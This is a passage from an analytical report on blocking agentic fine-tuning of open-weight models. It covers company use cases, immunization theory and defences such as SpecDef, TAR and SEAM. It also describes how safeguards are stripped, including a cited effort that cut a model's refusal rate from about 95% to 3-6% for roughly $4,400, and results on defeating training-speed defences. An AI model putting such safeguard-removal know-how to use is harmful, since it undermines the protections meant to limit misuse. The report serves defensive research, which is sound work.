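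The low cost comes from a simple way to produce trajectories. A stronger model, the teacher, starts from a randomly chosen function in the codebase and a vague complaint about it, and makes some change. The teacher then writes a description of the change, and tries to make the same change again with only the description to go on. The score for the second attempt is

r = (lines of the first change that also appear in the second) / (lines of the first change)

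If the first change has ten lines and the second attempt reproduces six of them, r is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the team would keep that trajectory. Nobody has to write or run tests, so a company can use this method on almost any code it owns.

Many imperfect changes pass such a filter, but stricter checking made little difference to the trained model. Shen and colleagues argue that a trajectory is valuable for the skills it shows, such as interpreting an instruction and navigating a codebase. If they are right, general skills are a large part of what a business pays for when it buys this kind of training, and a defence that removed them would also remove much of what the business was buying.

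Knowledge of a specific codebase matters too. Shen and colleagues tested specialization on Django, a widely used framework for building websites. After training on 8,000 Django trajectories, their model performed as well as its much stronger teacher. Training on twice as many trajectories from other codebases did not achieve this. However, Django is public, and both models had probably read a lot of it in earlier training. Private code would be new to both, and the Django test doesn't show whether specialization would work better or worse there.

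Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, has trained coding agents on a larger scale. In *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the KwaiKAT Team reports that different kinds of coding work often pulled training in conflicting directions, so it trained five specialist models, for areas such as bug repair, web pages and command-line work, and combined them into one. The team started from Kuaishou's own earlier model, KAT-Coder-V1, so a block in another company's new release would not have stopped this work.

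### Firms that train and firms that only run

Many companies use open-weight models, but far fewer are known to train them as agents. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees in the US House of Representatives published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee, 2026). The committees obtained documents and briefings from Cursor's maker Anysphere, the home-rental platform Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. The chairs want Chinese models out of federal work and sensitive infrastructure, so they have a reason to stress how widely the models are used, but the details about each company come largely from the companies themselves.

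The table draws on two news accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the investigation's findings on the three companies, and Fortune (2026) reports on Lindy, a startup that sells AI assistants.

| Company | Open model | Use | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | Coding agent | Yes, agentic |
| Airbnb | Qwen | Summarizing about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | Yes, but for summaries |
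| Airbnb | Qwen | Assistant that handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day | Customized, method unclear |
| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families | Various | None reported |
| Lindy | DeepSeek V4 | Replacing Anthropic's models | None reported |

Cursor is the only company that a perfect block on agentic fine-tuning would clearly have hurt. Airbnb's summarizer isn't agentic, because it reads a conversation and writes a paragraph, but an imprecise block might still interfere with it. The effect on Airbnb's assistant depends on what the company trained it to do. A block would stop that training if it covered looking up bookings and issuing refunds, but Airbnb would lose nothing if it only taught the assistant a tone of voice and wrote ordinary software to do the rest.

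DoorDash and Lindy seem to have chosen Chinese models for price and quality. If they don't intend to train those models further, they might not notice a block on learning from agentic data, provided that it didn't affect the models' existing abilities.

Some companies fine-tune open models with the help of an outside platform. Fireworks AI, for example, ran the model during Cursor's reinforcement learning, and Cursor's commercial licence for Kimi K2.5 also went through Fireworks. Such a platform could not offer its customers agentic fine-tuning of a model that resisted it. A company that fine-tunes its own closed models for customers could still offer this service, because it keeps the unprotected weights.

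### How many adopters fine-tune?

The available figures measure how much people run open-weight models, not who trains them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens that OpenRouter's American users requested went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The data leave out companies that run models on their own hardware, which are also the ones best placed to train them.

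Bot Mutiny also cites the House investigation's finding that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year from the leading website for open models. But a company may download a model many times, or download it once and never use it. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That count can include compressed copies and hobby projects as well as commercial fine-tunes, and it leaves out most models that companies have trained on private data, because they rarely publish them.

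These figures don't measure what share of adopters fine-tune, or what share of fine-tuning is agentic. Even a prominent case can go undisclosed at first. Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning its connection to Kimi K2.5, which came out only after outsiders investigated.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the missing share. In an invented example where 10,000 companies use an open model, a block would affect 100 companies if 1% of them train it as an agent, and 2,000 if 20% do. Counting companies also understates the loss when one of them sells its model to others. Cursor had more than a million daily users by March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Most of those users have probably never trained a model, but a block on Kimi K2.5 could have left them with a worse product or a higher bill.

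### What could a blocked customer do instead?

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hunt Instead of Wait*, provide some evidence of how much can be gained by writing better prompts and software. They gave models a database of hospital records, fitness-tracker data or company accounts, with tools to query it, and asked for insights without posing any question. Each model decided what to look for and when to stop. The researchers then checked its findings against a list of facts that the data could support.

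Additions to the surrounding software did not reliably help. One was a memory module, which summarized earlier steps in a note the model could read and update. With it, the accuracy of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B's final reports fell from 31.1% to 25.2% on company accounts and from 20.8% to 14.3% on hospital records, but rose from 32.9% to 35.9% on fitness data. Having the model reason for longer also had mixed results.

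Using a bigger model did not help much either. Among Qwen2.5 models, which had no explicit agentic training, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by less than 3%. Newer Qwen models that use fewer parameters for each token explored more persistently or reached higher scores. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the newer models' training, which emphasized reasoning and agentic ability throughout. That is plausible, but the generations differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of agentic training.

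Stating the goal helped most consistently. When the researchers turned the checklist items into explicit questions, accuracy rose substantially in most settings. This should reassure ordinary businesses, which usually know what they want an agent to do. Written instructions can also help them, as experts' procedures did in the tests by Xu, He and Fung described earlier.

However, the models in those tests could already use tools. Shen and colleagues point out that a model which cannot reliably produce valid tool calls cannot work as a coding agent, whatever its other abilities. Software can correct the format of a call, or offer the model a list of allowed actions, as Gan did for household chores. Writing such a list for repairing an unfamiliar program would be much harder.

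Cursor could have paid for a closed model of similar quality to Composer 2, but at a higher price. On CursorBench, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9%, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2%. Composer 2 launched at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 cost five to six times as much and Claude Opus 4.6 ten times as much.

The gap remained with the next version. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, cites an independent index of coding agents on which Composer 2.5 scored 63 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 at its highest setting. The average task cost $0.44 with Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Claude. Uren reports that American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones.

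Closed models have drawbacks besides price. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own coding agents, so Cursor would have depended on competitors for its main product if it had used their models. Airbnb told the House investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility" and open ones "full flexibility". Some closed models allow fine-tuning through small add-on sets of weights, but Shen and colleagues consider this often too impractical or expensive for large deployments. A company that cannot let its data leave its own machines may be unable to use a hosted model.

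**Switching to another open model** is probably the best option while good models without a block remain available. Cursor could have trained GLM-5 or some other model instead of Kimi K2.5. Running one without Cursor's training would not have been enough, since GLM-5, the only other open-weight model in its CursorBench comparison, scored 42.7% that way. Cursor chose Kimi after comparing candidates on coding knowledge and running costs, so the runner-up might have been somewhat worse or more expensive.

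DoorDash told the House investigators that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though one embedded in a larger system might take up to six months. A company that had fine-tuned its old model would also need to repeat the training, but it could reuse its trajectories and environments.

The supply of open models could shrink. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that China's commerce ministry has drafted export restrictions that might cover the country's best language models. In the most recent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Models already downloaded would still work, but they would gradually fall behind newer ones.

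The cost of breaking the block, and therefore who can afford it, depends on the defence. If removing a block took $50,000 of computing, after which the model trained normally, a small company would probably give up, since that is nearly 40 times what Shen and colleagues would spend on adapting a model to one codebase. It would be a minor expense for Cursor, which put more computing into Kimi K2.5 than Moonshot had.

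Current safeguards cost far less than that to remove. The House committees cite an assessment in which testers spent an estimated $4,400 to cut the refusal rate of a model from Zhipu, the GLM developer, from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. That is a little over three times the price of a specialized coding agent. Licence terms or lawyers may also stop legitimate companies from breaking a block, but they would not deter someone already willing to break the law. If anybody published an unblocked copy, everyone could use it.

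### Good substitutes weaken the block

When good substitutes exist, a block does less harm to legitimate users, but it also prevents less misuse. Suppose a hospital could fine-tune a model into an agent that completes 60% of its administrative tasks, and the best alternative completes 55%. With a block, the hospital loses 5 percentage points. Someone who wants the same kind of agent for fraud, and has the same alternatives, also loses only 5 points.

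The hospital and the fraudster may have different alternatives to an open model trained on this data. A company that sells access to a closed model can turn customers away, watch for abuse and close accounts. The hospital would normally pass such checks, but the fraudster would have to get around them. If a block pushed both towards closed models, it could therefore cost the hospital some money while denying the fraudster a capable agent. Pushing them towards other open models would not have this advantage, because anyone can download those.

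The loss also depends on the kind of agent. The results in *Hunt Instead of Wait* suggest that prompts and software work well for clearly stated tasks and poorly when a model has to find its own goals. If so, most businesses could do without agentic fine-tuning more easily than someone who wants an independent, open-ended agent, which would favour the defence. But many harmful tasks, such as fraud, also have clear goals.

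The number of models with a block may matter more than any of this. If one publisher released a non-agentic predictor that resisted agentic fine-tuning, companies that wanted an agent would choose another model, and so would most criminals. The block could still be worthwhile if the predictor were much more capable than other open models, since nobody could then get an equally good agent elsewhere. But legitimate customers would then want to train it too, and they would lose the most from the block.

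## Can training resistance tell unwanted learning from wanted learning?

Training resistance cannot distinguish between two users who fine-tune on identical data, because their updates are identical whatever their purposes. In practice, their data will differ somewhat. For one very simple kind of model, the limit on how far a defence can exploit that difference can be calculated exactly. It is less clear how much of this result applies to large language models.

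### Four conditions for a successful defence

Most of the theory comes from research on model immunization, the usual name for training resistance to harmful fine-tuning. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for immunization and lets the defender define harm, so a publisher of non-agentic models could count agentic skill as the harm.

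Resistance means that harmful training does not get far. Let M*_t be the protected model after t steps of training on the harmful dataset D_harm, let f measure how harmful the model has become, and let φ be the most harm the defender will accept. Strong resistance is then

f(M*_t, D_harm) ≤ φ for every number of steps t

Weak resistance only requires that passing φ takes more steps than the attacker can afford.

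Stability means that the protected model, before anyone fine-tunes it, does ordinary work about as well as the original. Generalization means that a defence built with one set of harmful examples also works against harmful examples the defender has never seen.

The last condition, trainability, concerns harmless fine-tuning:

g(M*_t1, D_ok) ≈ g(M_t2, D_ok), with |t1 − t2| ≤ ε

Here M is the unprotected model, D_ok is a harmless dataset, g measures performance on it, and ε is a small tolerance. The protected model must learn the harmless task about as well as the unprotected one, and in nearly the same number of steps.

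The 2024 paper calls trainability optional, because a defence that ruins all fine-tuning still stops harmful fine-tuning. It highlights the condition anyway because fine-tuning is very useful to businesses and researchers. It argues that without trainability, there would be strong pressure to undo the defence for harmless reasons. With agents, much of that pressure would come from companies like Cursor.

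The more widely a block generalizes, the less trainable it leaves the model. A block built on refund records also has to stop the model learning from records of bookings and bug repairs, or the trainer will use those instead. But each kind of work the block covers has legitimate customers who want to train the model to do it.

### One dataset on both sides

The conditions assume that D_harm and D_ok are different datasets. Suppose they are the same, and that the same test measures harm and usefulness. In an invented example, the publisher doesn't want anyone to train an agent that completes more than 60% of a set of office tasks. The unprotected model passes 60% after 200 steps of training, and ε is 20 steps. Trainability then requires the protected model to reach about the same score within 220 steps, while strong resistance requires that it never does. Weak resistance is possible, but it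 can add at most 20 steps, because any defence delays the customer as much as it delays the attacker.

The contradiction goes away if the two sides care about different scores. A shop tests its agent on refunds, while the publisher may worry about open-ended projects. Results from Xi and colleagues suggest that one training run can raise the refund score a lot and the open-ended score very little. A defence that let a model learn refunds but kept the skill from transferring to other tasks would satisfy both conditions for that dataset, but it would not stop somebody who trained on many kinds of work.

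A defence could also cap how capable the agent becomes. This would help if legitimate users needed a less capable agent than misusers do, but the opposite seems more likely. A fraudster can tolerate an agent that fails four times out of ten, which would be unacceptable to a bank.

Some definitions avoid the problem by leaving out benign tasks that are related to the harmful capability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, require that users can still adapt the model to tasks "unrelated to the designated harmful capability". This is reasonable if the capability is imitating one painter's style, since almost every other task is unrelated. But if the capability is acting over many steps, every refund agent and coding agent is related to it, so a defence could make all of them impossible to train and still meet the requirement.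 When someone claims that a defence preserves benign fine-tuning, it is therefore worth checking which tasks the testers counted as benign.

### How curvature sets the speed of training

Identical data is an extreme case. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a defence can do when the data differ, using a model simple enough to solve exactly.

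In their model, each input is a list of numbers. The publisher releases a fixed matrix θ, which turns the input into features. The user leaves θ alone and trains a set of weights w on top of it, so as to reduce

loss = ‖Xθw − Y‖²

X contains all the inputs in the user's dataset and Y contains the right answers. The publisher can influence this training only by choosing θ before release.

The speed of training depends on the shape of the loss. It may help to picture a valley with steep sides and a floor that slopes very gently. Someone walking downhill has to take small steps to avoid overshooting the steep sides, and small steps make slow progress along the floor. The Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvature of the loss in every direction. In this model it is, apart from a constant factor,

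H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

K is the covariance of the data, which shows how strongly the inputs vary in each direction. The condition number κ is the curvature in the steepest direction divided by the curvature in the flattest one. If w* is the best possible set of weights and w_t is what the user has after t steps, then with a suitable fixed step size

‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × ‖w_0 − w*‖²

When κ is 1, the valley is round and a single step reaches the bottom. The formula guarantees that the squared error falls to 1% of its starting value within 17 steps when κ is 4, and within 72 steps when κ is 16. Zheng and colleagues therefore look for a θ that makes κ much larger for the harmful data without raising it for the permitted data.

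### A worked example

Suppose each input has only two numbers. The permitted data vary mostly in the first number and the unwanted data vary mostly in the second:

K_permitted = diag(4, 1) and K_unwanted = diag(1, 4)

The notation diag(4, 1) means a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the publisher does nothing, θ is diag(1, 1) and both condition numbers are 4.

Suppose the publisher chooses θ = diag(1, 2), which doubles the second number. Curvature grows with the square of the stretch, so this multiplies the second entry of each covariance by 4. The permitted Hessian becomes diag(4, 4) and the unwanted one becomes diag(1, 16). The permitted condition number falls from 4 to 1, which makes permitted training faster, and the unwanted one rises from 4 to 16, which makes unwanted training slower.

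If both datasets have the covariance diag(4, 1), they have the same Hessian for every θ, and so the same condition number. Setting θ = diag(1, 2) would speed up training on both, and θ = diag(2, 1) would slow it down on both.

Zheng and colleagues make a broader claim that is too strong. They argue that no θ can do both jobs if the two covariances have the same singular vectors in the same order, which roughly means that both datasets vary most in the same direction, second most in the same direction, and so on. With K_permitted = diag(16, 1) and K_unwanted = diag(2, 1), both datasets vary most in the first number, yet θ = diag(1, 4) lowers the permitted condition number from 16 to 1 and raises the unwanted one from 2 to 8. The two condition numbers must be equal for every θ only if one covariance is a multiple of the other.

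Records that look alike can therefore still be separable. Zheng and colleagues tried their method on house sales, with each house described by 79 numbers. They split the houses by zoning category, and treated predicting lot size as the permitted task and predicting sale price as the harmful one. The method made the harmful task's condition number about 19 times larger and the permitted task's about 19 times smaller.

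The researchers also tested a version that only tried to make the harmful task harder to learn. It raised the harmful task's condition number 90-fold, but it also raised the permitted task's 72-fold. So the full method spared the permitted task because they had data for that task and optimized for it. A publisher of an open-weight model will not have data from every future customer.

### A limit on selectivity

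Zheng and colleagues' formula for the Hessian also leads to a general limit. The derivation below is not part of their work.

Take any direction v in the space of inputs, and divide the variation of the unwanted data in that direction by the variation of the permitted data. Let λmax and λmin be the largest and smallest values that this ratio can take. Mathematicians call them the extreme generalized eigenvalues of the two covariances. By definition, for every v,

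λmin × vᵀK_permitted v ≤ vᵀK_unwanted v ≤ λmax × vᵀK_permitted v

Because this holds for every v, it holds for v = θu, where u is any direction of length 1. Substituting θu turns each covariance into the matching Hessian:

λmin × uᵀH_permitted u ≤ uᵀH_unwanted u ≤ λmax × uᵀH_permitted u

So the steepest curvature for the unwanted data is at most λmax times the steepest for the permitted data, and the flattest is at least λmin times the flattest. Dividing one by the other gives

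κ_unwanted ≤ (λmax / λmin) × κ_permitted

The publisher can reach this limit by choosing the θ that makes κ_permitted equal to 1, but no θ can exceed it. The table shows the limit for a few pairs of datasets.

| Permitted data | Unwanted data | λmax / λmin |
|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 4) | 16 |
| diag(16, 1) | diag(2, 1) | 8 |
| diag(4, 1) | diag(3, 1) | 1.33 |
| diag(4, 1) | diag(4, 1) | 1 |

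In the third row, a publisher who wanted a condition number of 1,000 for unwanted learning would have to accept one of at least 750 for permitted learning.

If the unwanted data vary in a direction that the permitted data never use, λmax is infinite and there is no limit. This case favours the defender, but unused directions may be scarce when the target is broad. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) describes a defence that depends on finding directions the harmful samples don't use. It blocks the gradient with a matrix that sends the model's internal vectors for all those samples to zero. As the number of harmful samples grows, their vectors tend to fill the whole space, and the zero matrix may be the only one that does this. The method then uses the directions in which the samples vary least. Records of agents doing many different jobs would presumably fill the space quickly.

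### When the unwanted data is a mixture of permitted data

General agents seem to come from training on many kinds of ordinary work, so the unwanted dataset may be several permitted ones combined. The simple model gives a discouraging result for this case, though this result too goes beyond what Zheng and colleagues prove.

Combining datasets adds their covariances, and therefore their Hessians. The largest curvature of the sum is at most the sum of the largest curvatures, and its smallest curvature is at least the sum of the smallest ones, so the mixture's condition number is at most the largest condition number among its parts. If every customer's dataset remains easy to train on, the combined dataset does too.

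Suppose refund records have covariance diag(4, 1) and bug repairs have diag(1, 4). Each has a condition number of 4, but their sum is diag(5, 5), with condition number 1. The variety makes the mixture easier to learn from than either part. To slow learning from the mixture, the publisher could choose θ = diag(1, 4), which raises its condition number to 16. Refunds then stay at 4, but bug repairs rise to 64, so a company that only wants to repair bugs is worse off than someone building a general agent.

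This result assumes that each customer's data vary at least a little in every direction, which may not be true of narrow datasets. If refunds varied in only one direction and bug repairs only in the other, a model could learn each quickly alone but the mixture slowly. Someone could avoid that slowdown by training on refunds first and bug repairs afterwards. Xi and colleagues found that models can learn several environments in turn without forgetting much.

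### What the right answers change

The Hessian in this model depends on the inputs and θ but not on the target outputs Y, so two trainers who have the same inputs but want different outputs face the same curvature. The model also has no term for the purpose of the training.

Language models use a different loss, but something similar is approximately true of them. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard approximation to the Hessian that averages over the answers the model itself would give, so it doesn't depend on the correct answers in the dataset. In a trajectory, however, the same text can be both an answer and an input. The payment call in a refund record, for example, is an answer when the model is trained to predict it, then part of the input when the model predicts the next step.

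The right answers still affect the speed of training, because they determine which way the weights have to move. Two tasks with the same inputs and the same condition number can therefore train at different speeds. With a Hessian of diag(1, 16) and a step size of 1/16, a task that requires a change only in the steep direction is complete after one step. If the task requires a change only in the flat direction, the remaining error shrinks by a sixteenth at each step and takes 72 steps to fall to 1% of its initial value.

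So a defence could in principle separate two tasks that call for different responses to the same prompt. For example, when harmful fine-tuning removes refusals, the permitted response is to refuse and the unwanted one is to comply. Henderson and colleagues hindered learning about gender but not about professions, and those tasks also had different answers. Summarizing a customer's complaint and calling a refund tool are different responses too, so a defence might spare people who don't want to train agents.

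It offers much less to customers who do, because a hospital's agent and a fraudster's would need many of the same answers as well as the same inputs.

### SpecDef, a defence that slows everything

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes SpecDef, short for spectral deformation. This method makes a model very hard to fine-tune on any data, whether the learning is wanted or unwanted, while leaving its outputs almost unchanged.

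SpecDef greatly enlarges the top singular values of some of the model's weight matrices, the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in its strongest directions. It then adds a layer next to each of these matrices that shrinks those directions by the same amount. The model's output stays the same, but the curvature of the loss rises enormously. Training steps of normal size therefore overshoot and wreck the model, while steps small enough to be safe hardly change it.

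The two-number example shows why this affects everybody. Let θ be diag(1000, 1), and divide the first of the weights on top by 1,000 so that the output stays the same. The curvature in the first direction rises by a factor of a million. The condition number is now 4 million for the permitted data, with covariance diag(4, 1), and 250,000 for the unwanted data, with covariance diag(1, 4). The permitted task happens to be affected more, but training is hopelessly slow for both.

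Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which an earlier method had removed hazardous biological knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on a test of that knowledge above 60% within 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate (which sets the size of each step). With SpecDef applied to five layers at a multiplier of 10,000, the model broke down after about ten steps at all five learning rates they tried, meaning that its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had more than doubled. Three training algorithms that were more sophisticated also failed when the multiplier was high enough.

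People who only run the model would notice little difference in quality, since even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than 1 point. They may need more memory, though, because treating every layer of a small model increased its size from about 360 million parameters to 876 million.

SpecDef does well on three of the four conditions if nobody tries to defeat it: it resists training, keeps the model stable, and generalizes. It generalizes because the defender builds it without a harmful dataset, and so cannot choose the wrong one. Selective defences generalize less well. Li and colleagues found that several of them lost much of their effect when the trainer used different data for the same capability. SpecDef achieves its generality by giving up the fourth condition, trainability.

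Rosati and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that later work could tie the slowdown to particular data. Such work may already exist. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2026 paper from the same group, *Distribution-specific curvature control with finite-sample guarantees for open-weight safety*.

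The SpecDef paper also proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can defeat a broad class of defences that work by controlling training speed, restoring fast training with overhead that grows only linearly. Rosati and colleagues therefore recommend such defences for preventing accidents, such as a user unintentionally removing a model's safeguards, but not for stopping determined attackers. These defences suit agentic training poorly, because a small company without specialist staff would lose the ability to fine-tune, while a well-funded criminal group might keep it.

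### How far the simple model reaches

The argument about identical data holds however complicated the model is. The limit for partly overlapping data is less secure, because it assumes that the user trains only the last layer and that the features never change. Someone who fine-tunes a language model can retrain all of it, which changes the features, so a limit calculated at release may stop applying.

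Zheng and colleagues did get their method to work on two image-recognition networks, although they still trained only a final layer on top. When the harmful task was recognizing car models, the method separated the harmful and permitted condition numbers by a factor of about 3 on the first network and 35 on the second, compared with 356 in the house-price experiment. The first network also lost about 6 points of accuracy on its original task.

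A large condition number does not guarantee slow training. Nguyen and colleagues call it "necessary but not sufficient", because the formula above gives only an upper limit on the remaining error. The real error may be far lower, as in the task that needed one step with a condition number of 16. They prove that progress also depends on how large the gradients are near the released weights. If the harmful loss is steep there, training can move quickly at first despite the large condition number. They therefore designed their method, BECON, to flatten the harmful loss around the release point as well, and in their tests it largely preserved ordinary fine-tuning. Flattening gives defenders a second tool, and the condition-number bound does not limit how selective it can be. It still depends on gradients from sample data, so it cannot separate identical datasets either.

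Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also warn against judging a model by what it can do at release. In their smallest example, a model receives x, which is either +1 or −1, and outputs a × x. The right answer is x. With a = 0, the output is always 0 and contains no information about the answer. One gradient step with step size 1 sets a to 1, after which the model is always right. The input already contained all the information the task required. A predictor that has never called a tool could likewise need very little training to start doing so.

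Some evidence suggests that selectivity improves with model size. *DETER* (2026) describes models whose developer suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining. As suppression increased, more medical fine-tuning was needed to restore the knowledge, and the harm to general performance was small at first but later large. For the same harm to general performance, larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover the knowledge. But medicine has its own vocabulary, which agentic skill does not. The comparison also measures harm by how well the model predicts general text, not by how well it learns other tasks.

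### Measuring the overlap

The theory does not settle how much wanted and unwanted agentic training have in common inside a real model. That has to be measured, and we know of no published measurement for agentic datasets, though we did not search for one specifically.

A useful study would start with a model that has not yet trained on agent records, such as the earlier of the ZGCM Team's two released versions. It would need several groups of data. Refunds, bug repairs and bookings could represent what businesses want, and long, open-ended projects with unfamiliar tools could represent what the publisher wants to prevent. Summaries of support calls would show the effect on customers who don't need an agent.

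The cheapest measurement compares gradients. If someone takes a small training step of size η on a permitted batch, the loss on an unwanted batch changes by approximately

−η × (gradient on the permitted batch · gradient on the unwanted batch)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing that sum by the product of the gradients' lengths gives a number between −1 and 1. A value near 1 would mean a step that teaches refunds also teaches open-ended work, and a value near 0 would mean the two are largely unrelated. Random variation between batches keeps the value below 1 even for identical tasks, so the researchers should also compare two halves of the same dataset. They should repeat the measurement during training because the gradients change as the model learns.

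A defender could also estimate λmax / λmin from the model's internal features, but that ratio depends entirely on the two most extreme directions. In a model with thousands of dimensions, sampling error could make it look large even if the datasets came from the same source. Relying on it would lead the defender to overestimate how selective a block could be.

The most convincing test would be to build a block against the open-ended projects, then train protected and unprotected models on every group of data and count the steps each needs to reach the same score. If the block made open-ended projects take 50 times as long to learn and refunds 1.2 times as long, it would be selective. If the figures were 50 and 40, it would be little better than SpecDef for a business that wants an agent. Each run would need its own well-chosen learning rate, since a poor choice can make a protected model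 look more resistant than it is. The test should also cover training by reward, which the 2024 immunization conditions do not.

If training on summaries proceeded normally but training on refunds and bug repairs slowed as much as training on open-ended projects, the block would separate acting from answering but not one agent from another.

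## What have existing defences cost ordinary fine-tuning when tested?

Published tests suggest that a model can resist one kind of training and still learn other things almost normally. For two recent defences, researchers fine-tuned protected and unprotected models on the same harmless tasks, and the protected models scored at most 2.2 percentage points lower. But those tasks had little in common with what the defences blocked, and none involved acting as an agent. If a publisher blocked agentic learning, a shop training a model to handle refunds would be attempting what the defence is meant to stop, so the relevant test results would be those for attackers, not those for harmless tasks.

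Many papers report less about how well the protected model can still be fine-tuned than about its benchmark scores as released. Those scores matter to people who only run the model, but they can look fine even when fine-tuning has become almost impossible, as with SpecDef.

### Two tasks from the same biographies

The oldest of these experiments is still good evidence that a block can be selective. Henderson and colleagues ran it on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Learning to identify gender was the blocked task, and learning to identify profession from the same texts was the permitted one.

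The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because with the original pronouns even a network with random weights could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples. Their method then simulated an attack in each round by training a copy of the model on gender for a few steps, and adjusted the original so that the copy would have done worse. It also trained the original on professions, which kept it from forgetting everything.

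After 50,000 rounds, the researchers attacked the model themselves, trying 50 combinations of training settings and repeating the whole search six times. The protected model learned to identify gender no better than a network with random weights, so its earlier training no longer helped. Rehearsal was essential. An older technique, which only strips information about gender from the released model, made no visible difference after fine-tuning.

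This result is a counterexample to the claim that a defence must block every task that resembles its target. The tasks used identical texts, so the defence can only have separated them by their different answers, which a defence that relied on curvature alone could not have done. The tasks were also related, since some professions employ far more women than men.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about trainability. The protected model learned professions from a few examples better than ordinary BERT-tiny did, but it had already trained on professions during the rehearsals. Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that this favours their method, and leave open whether a protected model could still learn permitted tasks it had never seen. They showed that suitable weights exist for one pair of tasks, but a publisher would need weights that suit thousands of customers whose tasks it doesn't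 know.

### Blocking knowledge of weapons

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to a much larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its method, TAR, blocks expert knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. TAR first scrambles the model's internal representation of this knowledge, then trains the model for 750 rounds against simulated attacks of 64 steps each.

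The earlier method had tried to make the attacker's loss as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the loss rose only at the start of each attack and then fell again. They got better results by making the model as uncertain as possible throughout the attack. The measure of uncertainty is

entropy = −Σ p(token) × log p(token), summed over all possible next tokens

Entropy is highest when the model gives every possible next token the same probability. A second part of the training keeps the model's behaviour on other text close to the original.

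The permitted task was economics. After two training passes through economics texts, scores on school-level economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7% for the model with the biology block and from 58.6% to 62.8% for the model with the chemistry block. Their scores on the blocked subjects stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

So a model protected by TAR can still learn, but this test doesn't measure how much TAR hindered its learning, because Tamirisa and colleagues did not give an unprotected model the same training. TAR had already lowered general knowledge considerably, so part of the five-point gain may have come from recovering what TAR had removed.

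Tamirisa and colleagues also warn ordinary users to keep blocked material out of their training data, or the fine-tuned model may perform poorly. This advice is hard to follow. They found a significant amount of blocked material in the instruction data they had used to preserve ordinary abilities, and had to clean it and retrain their models.

RepNoise, a 2024 method from Rosati and others, pushes the model's internal representation of harmful text towards random noise. Later papers often compare their methods with RepNoise, but the TAR, SEAM and BECON papers report only how well it resists attack and how capable the model is before the attack. In the TAR paper, a RepNoise model scores 6.2 on a conversation test and unprotected Llama-3-8B scores 8.1, but the gap does not show how much RepNoise lowers the score, because the RepNoise model was built on the older Llama-2-7B.

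### Making harmful training destroy the model

The defence called SEAM punishes the attacker. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, wanted a model that loses its general ability when somebody trains it to answer harmful requests. They used 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, and 4,000 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. SEAM adjusts the weights to lower

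similarity = (g_harm · g_general) / (‖g_harm‖ × ‖g_general‖)

where g_harm and g_general are the gradients on the two sets. This is the gradient comparison described earlier. When it is close to −1, a training step that makes harmful answers more probable makes good ordinary answers less probable.

Suppose, for illustration, that both gradients have length 1, their similarity is −0.8 and the step size is 0.01. Each step of harmful training then raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.008. If that continued for 250 steps, the loss would rise by 2, and the probability of the right next token would fall to about a seventh of what it was before.

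Two more parts of the method support the trap. The first makes harmful answers very improbable at the start, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage to the model. The second trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Without this refusal training, the model lost nearly all its general ability before any attack.

BECON also targets harmful answers. Nguyen and colleagues designed it to flatten the harmful loss around the released weights. It slows harmful training but is not designed to make the model unusable.

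### Scores after permitted fine-tuning

SEAM and BECON both include direct comparisons on the same 2023 model. The table's last two columns give accuracy after permitted fine-tuning, except for AlpacaEval, which scores the quality of open-ended answers.

| Defence | Model | Blocked target | Permitted task | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task blocking | BERT-tiny | Identifying gender | Identifying profession | Lower | Higher, after a head start |
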